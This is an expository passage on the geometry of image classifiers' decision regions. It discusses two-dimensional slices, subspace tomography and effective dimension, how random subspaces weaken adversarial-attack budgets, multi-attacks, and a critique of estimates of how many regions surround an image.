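Researchers often study decision regions in only a few dimensions of the input space. The simplest tool is the slice, a flat two-dimensional cut. The researcher picks two directions *u* and *v* from an image *x*, runs the classifier on *x* + *au* + *bv* for a grid of values of *a* and *b*, and colours each grid point by its predicted label. The map is easy to read, but it leaves out 3,070 of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. A class missing from the map may have a region very close to *x* in some other direction. With carefully chosen *u* and *v*, the map can also show patterns that are nothing like those in the rest of the space.

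### Searching random subspaces for a class

In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) searched larger random subspaces for one class at a time, instead of mapping every point of a plane. They call the method subspace tomography.

Each search starts from a training image *x*₀ that does not belong to the target class. The researchers draw *k* random directions of length 1, all perpendicular to one another, and allow only changes that combine them:

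*x* = *x*₀ + θ₁*v*₁ + … + θₖ*v*ₖ.

Gradient descent then adjusts the *k* numbers θ₁ to θₖ to maximize the probability the network assigns to the target class. The researchers record the highest probability reached, repeat the search ten times with new images and directions, and do the same for other values of *k*. They then fit a smooth curve to the results and read off the number of dimensions at which the probability reaches 50%.

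The number of dimensions that random subspaces need to meet a class's region can be used to measure the region's own dimension. In ordinary three-dimensional space, a randomly placed line and plane nearly always meet, while two random lines nearly always miss. In *n* dimensions, two randomly placed flat sets generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least *n*. So if random subspaces need *k* dimensions to meet the region, it behaves like a flat set with *n* − *k* dimensions. Fort and colleagues call *n* − *k* the region's effective dimension.

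In a ResNet20 with more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, all ten classes had an effective dimension above 3,000, out of a possible 3,072. The search therefore needed fewer than 72 random dimensions, or 2.3% of the total, to reach 50% confidence in any class. That includes bird, truck and ship, each a hard target for one-pixel attacks on at least one network. By contrast, only about 98 directions account for 90% of the variance among the photographs within a CIFAR-10 class.

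A second ResNet20, trained from different starting weights, gave similar results overall. The comparison covered the ten single classes and the borders between two, three and four classes, where the search aimed for equal probabilities. Some single classes could still have changed places in the ranking, so the overall similarity does not contradict the finding that retraining can change the hardest target.

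The 50% threshold is stricter than a targeted attack requires. With ten classes, a label can be the classifier's top prediction with a probability just above 10%, so an attack may reach the target label in a subspace with fewer dimensions than it needs to reach 50%.

### What the effective dimension leaves out

A region can have a high effective dimension and still be far from a given photograph. In a network with only two classes and a flat boundary between them, almost every straight line through the photograph crosses the boundary. A search in a single random dimension therefore finds the other class, whether the boundary is 0.1 or 1,000 units away.

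The formal definition also leaves out distance. The directions from the starting image to every point of the region form a patch on a sphere of radius 1. The patch's Gaussian width is the largest dot product between any direction in the patch and a vector of *n* random numbers from a standard normal distribution, averaged over many such vectors. The effective dimension is the square of this width. A region twice as far away and twice as large gives the same patch and therefore the same effective dimension.

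Fort and colleagues set no perturbation budget, and the search they describe has no step that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, so it could end far from the photograph or at a point that is not a valid image. Their result is good evidence that a ResNet20 has a confident region for every CIFAR-10 label somewhere in the unlimited input space, but it does not show which labels are reachable within 8/255, or even within the valid pixel range. They also found that how they chose the starting points made no difference, which suggests that the measurement depends more on the overall layout of the regions than on the surroundings of a photograph.

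The rule for flat sets needs some care when the set is a curved region. Fort and colleagues justify it with Gordon's theorem, a 1988 result in high-dimensional geometry. For a region of effective dimension *D*, the theorem implies that a random *k*-dimensional subspace through the starting image misses the region with a probability of at least about

1 − 3.5 e^(−(√(*n* − *k*) − √*D*)²/18),

as long as *D* is smaller than *n* − *k*. For a CIFAR-10 network and a search in 10 dimensions, at least 99% of subspaces miss any region with an effective dimension of up to about 2,030. A failed search in 10 dimensions is therefore exactly what we should expect even from a region that extends in two thirds of all dimensions.

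The theorem can guarantee that a search misses a region, but not that it hits one. For example, a region made of tiny specks scattered finely and evenly in every direction around the image has a Gaussian width nearly as large as that of the whole sphere. Its effective dimension is therefore close to *n*, but a random plane almost always passes between the specks. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026) applies the same geometry to subspaces of a network's weights. It describes a sharp change from nearly certain misses to nearly certain hits when the target set is bounded, closed and convex. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points. Decision regions need not be convex, so this result may not apply to them.

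Gordon's theorem still gives a lower limit on a region's effective dimension, because random subspaces would rarely hit a region whose effective dimension was very small. If half of all random 72-dimensional subspaces through an image meet the region, the theorem implies an effective dimension of at least about 2,390. Fort and colleagues get a figure of more than 3,000 by also assuming that the region follows the exact rule for flat sets. Gradient descent can miss a region that the subspace meets, which would make the measured effective dimension too low.

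### Training data, random labels and ensembles

The effective dimension depends heavily on how the network was trained. Fort and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, until each network labelled its whole training set correctly. With the smallest sets, the effective dimensions were far below 3,072. They rose for every class as the training set grew, and rose again when the researchers added altered copies of the images. Wider networks also had higher effective dimensions.

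A network trained on shuffled labels has to memorise each image's label, because the labels have nothing to do with the content. Its confident regions are harder to find in a random subspace than those of a network trained on the real labels. However, Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, found that a ResNet-50 trained on shuffled labels was easier to attack than one trained on the real labels. The attack used a single perturbation to give many images their own target labels, and it could change more images at once on the network with shuffled labels. The two experiments used different networks and measured different things, but together they show that a class can be hard to find in random subspaces and still be easy to reach when the attack can choose any direction.

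Results on random noise also suggest that a high effective dimension does not mean that a class's region lies close to images of other classes. Fort and colleagues trained WideResNets of 11 widths, with 15 sets of starting weights for each. The networks with higher effective dimensions for the aeroplane and car classes made fewer additional errors when the researchers added noise to the test images. If a high effective dimension did mean closeness, we might expect these networks to make more additional errors.

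Ensembles are an exception to the link between accuracy and effective dimension. An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks, which usually improves accuracy, but it lowered the effective dimension of every class. For small ensembles, the number of dimensions the search needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks, so if one network needed 20 dimensions, three would need about 60. Fort and colleagues explain this by the flat-set rule. The confident regions of different networks have more or less unrelated orientations, so a point in all of them has to satisfy each network's constraints separately.

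Some of this effect may come from the 50% threshold. If one network gives the target a probability of 90% and another gives it 5%, the average is 47.5%. The target may well still have the highest average probability, but the search counts as a failure. Using an ensemble can therefore shrink the region where the target's probability exceeds 50% more than it shrinks the region where the target is the most probable label.

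### How a subspace weakens the budget

To find out which classes an attack can reach, we need to know how restricting it to a subspace changes the distance. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) measured this for untargeted attacks on networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They drew a new random subspace for each image, ran a 16-step gradient attack within it and clipped the result to valid pixel values. In most experiments, the attack could change only a random selection of the input numbers. On MNIST with an L2 budget, they also used subspaces with completely random orientations, with similar results.

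For budgets in the *p*-norm with *p* greater than 1, the success rate in *k* of *n* dimensions depended almost entirely on a single quantity,

ε (*k*/*n*)^(1/*q*), where 1/*p* + 1/*q* = 1.

The effective budget shrinks with the square root of *k*/*n* under L2, where *q* is 2, and in proportion to *k*/*n* under L∞, where *q* is 1. For example, an attack that can change a quarter of the pixel values with an L2 budget of 2 should succeed about as often as one that can change all of them with a budget of 1. On ImageNet, with the L∞ budget unchanged, success dropped significantly only when the attack could change less than about 10% of the values.

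The rule follows from the linear account, in which the distance is the logit gap divided by the length of the gradient difference. An attack restricted to a subspace can use only the component of the gradient difference within that subspace. A random *k*-dimensional subspace captures on average *k*/*n* of the squared length, and so about √(*k*/*n*) of the length. The distance therefore grows by a factor of about √(*n*/*k*). The table shows how many times smaller an L2 budget effectively becomes.

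| Dimensions searched | MNIST digit (*n* = 784) | CIFAR-10 photograph (*n* = 3,072) | 224-pixel photograph (*n* = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 39 | 274 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 17.5 | 123 |
| 72 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 46 |
| 1,000 | – | 1.8 | 12 |

The first row covers slices, where searching a random plane through a CIFAR-10 photograph with an L2 budget of 1 should reveal about as much as searching all dimensions with a budget of 1/39, or 0.026. Godfrey and colleagues do not state the smallest number of dimensions they tested, so applying their rule to planes may be an extrapolation.

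Drawing many random planes does not help much. In the linear account, the chance that a plane captures more than *t* times the average squared length is about e^(−*t*). The best of a million planes would typically capture about 14 times the average, which shortens the distance by a factor of √14, or about 3.7. On CIFAR-10, the distance would still be about 10 times longer than in the full space.

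In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) worked out what a subspace needs for such an attack to succeed. They call a subspace adversarially viable if, for nearly all images, at least a share α of the gradient's length lies within it. If the subspace is perpendicular to the gradient, small moves within it barely change the score. Their main theorem also requires that, for nearly all images, the gradient is long enough, and that it does not change too quickly as the image changes. Under these conditions, and up to a limit on ε, the attack can fool at least the share of images whose score divided by gradient length is at most αε/2, minus small allowances for images that do not meet the conditions.

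One of their results guarantees that at least 6.4% of the gradient's length lies in a random 50-dimensional subspace for at least 99.6% of CIFAR-10 images. For a random plane, it can never guarantee any positive share for more than about 26% of images. An attacker who knows the gradients can do much better by choosing the subspace. Earlier work on universal perturbations had collected the gradient directions of many images and kept the few directions in which they vary most. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that the resulting subspace is adversarially viable if those directions account for most of the variation. In their tests, moving along the single best direction fooled the networks on a rapidly growing share of images as the budget increased.

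Their theory covers only classifiers with two classes, and Godfrey and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so applying either result to a chosen target is an inference. The inference is reasonable when comparing only the source and target classes, because restricting the attack to a random subspace shortens the difference between their gradients just as it shortens any other gradient difference. But the target's score must also exceed that of every other class, which can be impossible when the search is restricted to a plane.

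### Why a missing class may still be close

On a two-dimensional slice, a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs becomes a linear classifier with two, *a* and *b*. A class that meets the condition for impossible outputs in this two-input classifier cannot have the highest score anywhere on the slice, however far it extends, but the same class may have a large region in the full space.

A search along a line can miss a class whose region is nearby. Suppose a classifier has two inputs, *x* and *y*, and three classes with logits −*x*, *x* and *y* − 0.1. Along the line *y* = 0, the third class always has a logit of −0.1, while one of the other two has a logit of at least 0, so a one-dimensional map along this line never shows the third class. Yet the third class's region is only about 0.11 away from the point (0.05, 0), which the classifier assigns to the second class.

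A class can also be missing because the map is too small. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack reached a random target at an average L2 distance of 0.33. By the square-root rule, the same target would be about 13 units away in a random plane, a root-mean-square change of 59 grey levels. On their ImageNet network, the distance would grow from 0.96 to about 350. Random changes of that size would push about half of the pixel values out of the valid range, so a slice of valid images would probably not show the target. These figures are rough, because networks are unlikely to stay linear over such distances and the target's score also has to exceed those of the other classes. Still, they show why a slice may contain only two or three labels even when an invisible change can reach all the others.

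Random sampling of the whole cube has a related weakness, as the white-noise tests showed. If a million uniformly random points all miss a class, its region could still fill up to three millionths of the cube, at 95% confidence. A region of that size adds only about 2.0 units of L2 distance to the concentration bound, and a billion misses would raise this only to about 2.5. The bound does not apply to photographs, but failing to find a class in the sample is no evidence that the class is far from them.

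### Slices made to order

A slice can also exaggerate how common a class is. Fort started from a CIFAR-10 photograph of a biplane and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. He designed a picture by assigning a label to each of 288 grid points on the slice, then optimised the slice's two directions, rather than drawing them at random, until the network gave those labels. The map spells "AGI" in points labelled "laptop", next to a tortoise made of points labelled "turtle", on a background of "daisy".

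The map is better evidence of what optimisation can find than of what typically surrounds the biplane. The network gives the three labels at points on the map, so it has a region for each, but the areas on the map don't measure the regions' volumes. The large area labelled "daisy" therefore doesn't show that most of the space around the biplane belongs to that class. Fort also doesn't describe a step that keeps the inputs valid.

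An attacker can just as easily choose the labels along a single direction. With one perturbation *P*, Fort made the network give five different chosen labels to *x* + *P*, *x* + 2*P* and so on up to *x* + 5*P*. He designed another to give the label "nematode" at all of the first 60 multiples, and the label persisted to about the 160th.

These are special cases of what Fort calls a multi-attack, in which one perturbation gives each of many images its own target label. He summed the images' cross-entropy losses and followed the gradient of the total. At 224 pixels, 200 steps were enough to reach every target in batches of up to about 160 images. In larger batches, more images reached their targets in total, but some failed, probably because the search concentrated on the easier ones. The images were enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs, and images of random noise worked equally well. Higher resolutions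 allowed more images and smaller L∞ changes, although Fort notes that even the smaller changes were large compared with the usual 8/255.

Multi-attacks also provide evidence about which targets are reachable, because a perturbation that works on 160 images at once is a successful targeted attack on each of them. If the 160 targets were selected at random from ImageNet's thousand labels, few labels can have been unreachable at that perturbation size, though some could have been. If 18 labels were unreachable from every image, 160 randomly selected targets would avoid all of them about 5% of the time.

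### Counting the regions around an image

Fort used the multi-attacks to estimate how many regions surround an image. Suppose there are *N* regions within some distance of each image, and that a perturbation into one of them gives each image a random label out of *C*. The chance that all *n* images get the right labels is then 1/*C*ⁿ. (Here *n* is the number of images.) To find a perturbation that works, the attacker needs about *C*ⁿ regions to choose from, so

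*N* ≈ *C*ⁿ.

With a thousand labels, this gives 10³⁰⁰ regions for 100 images and 10⁴⁸⁰ for 160. Fort writes the estimate as 10 to a power of the order of 100, and argues that no defence could deal with so many regions one by one.

The following example shows that the argument does not work. Take two images and a perturbation δ. Let the first image's label depend only on whether the first coordinate of δ is positive or negative, and the second image's label only on the sign of the second coordinate:

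| First coordinate of δ | Second coordinate of δ | Label of image 1 | Label of image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | cat | cat |
| Negative | Positive | cat | dog |
| Positive | Negative | dog | cat |
| Positive | Positive | dog | dog |

An attacker can produce all four combinations, so the formula gives *N* = 4. But each image has only two regions around it, one for each label. With 160 images and 160 coordinates, the formula would give 2¹⁶⁰ regions, or about 10⁴⁸, and each image would still have two. The same construction works with a thousand labels if we divide each coordinate's range into a thousand intervals. Each image then has a thousand regions, one per label, and every combination of targets is possible.

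The formula is wrong because it treats cells in the combined label map of all the images as regions around a single image. These cells are formed by overlaying the images' label maps, so that the boundaries from every map together divide the space of perturbations. Two images with two regions each can produce four cells, and *n* images with *C* regions each can produce *C*ⁿ. Multi-attacks therefore require many cells, but not necessarily many regions around any one image. There could be as few as one region per label, which would fit the evidence in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* that decision regions are connected. But a connected region can enter a small ball around an image in several places, so the number of separate pieces within a given perturbation budget remains unknown.

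A multi-attack needs enough independent directions. If the network were linear around each image, fixing all the logit differences for one image would take 999 equations. A 224×224 color photograph has 150,528 values to adjust, which is enough for about 150 images if the equations are independent. This is close to Fort's 160, but probably by coincidence. An attack only needs the target class to have the highest logit, so it does not have to fix every difference. This count would also grow with the square of the image width, whereas the number of images Fort could attack seemed to grow with the logarithm of the width. Still, the calculation shows that controlling many images at once does not require an enormous number of regions.

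Fort's experiment with noisy copies fits this reading. He made 64 copies of one image, added different random noise to each, and tried to give each copy its own label with a single perturbation. With weak noise, this failed because the perturbation affected the copies in nearly the same way. The copies behaved like 64 unrelated images only when the noise was so strong that the network no longer recognised the original. If tiny regions with unrelated labels filled the space around an image, even weak noise should have been enough to separate the copies.

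### Checking low-dimensional views against the full space

A subspace shows the nearest boundaries better if its directions come from attacks in the full space. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, built such subspaces around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they used an untargeted attack to find a short change that moved it across a boundary. They then looked for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, then one perpendicular to both, and so on for up to 50 directions. All the changed images had to be valid.

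The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next. On the ordinarily trained network, the changes became noticeable only after the 50th direction. The boundary was usually not much further away along random combinations of these directions. These distances cover only the sampled directions in which the boundary lay within the valid pixel range, which were at least 40% on the ordinary network and at least 60% on an adversarially trained one.

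The boundary curved much less in random subspaces than in the subspaces found by attacks, and the difference in curvature between ordinarily and adversarially trained classifiers was also smaller. A researcher who looked only at random subspaces would therefore underestimate both how curved the boundaries are and how much adversarial training flattens them.

Paiton and colleagues also counted which wrong labels appeared along the 50 directions. In most cases, adversarial training increased the number of different labels near an image, and it made their distribution more even for every source class except bird and ship. This seems to contradict Shamir and colleagues' expectation that adversarial training should make similar classes relatively easier targets, as well as the finding that an adversarially trained network mostly labelled attacked cat images as other animals. But those cat images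 came from a search for any nearby error, whereas the later of the 50 directions lead to boundaries further away. On the adversarially trained network, changes were already visible from about the 20th direction. So similar classes could still be the closest, while other classes make up most of the rest.

A label that never appears along the 50 directions may still be close, because the attack was untargeted. At each step, the search accepts whichever wrong class it reaches first, and another class may lie just behind it. A direct check would run a targeted attack in the full space toward each label missing from a slice, or from a subspace like these, starting from the same photograph and staying within a stated budget.

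Small images and toy data make this problem look milder than it is. When an input has only two numbers, the slice is the whole space, so it misses nothing. With three, the square-root rule weakens the budget by a factor of only 1.2, compared with 39 on CIFAR-10 and 274 at 224 pixels. Dohmatob and colleagues tested their bounds on simulated data and on the MNIST digits 0 and 8. Fort and colleagues' class-by-class results cover CIFAR-10 and a selection of CIFAR-100 classes, all at 32 pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that most empirical studies of concentration or robustness also use images this small. Fort's multi-attacks did use 224-pixel inputs and a thousand labels, but the photographs were enlarged from 32 pixels and the perturbations were large. Those experiments don't show how many of ImageNet's labels lie within a small budget of an ordinary full-size photograph, or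 which of them a random slice through it would miss.
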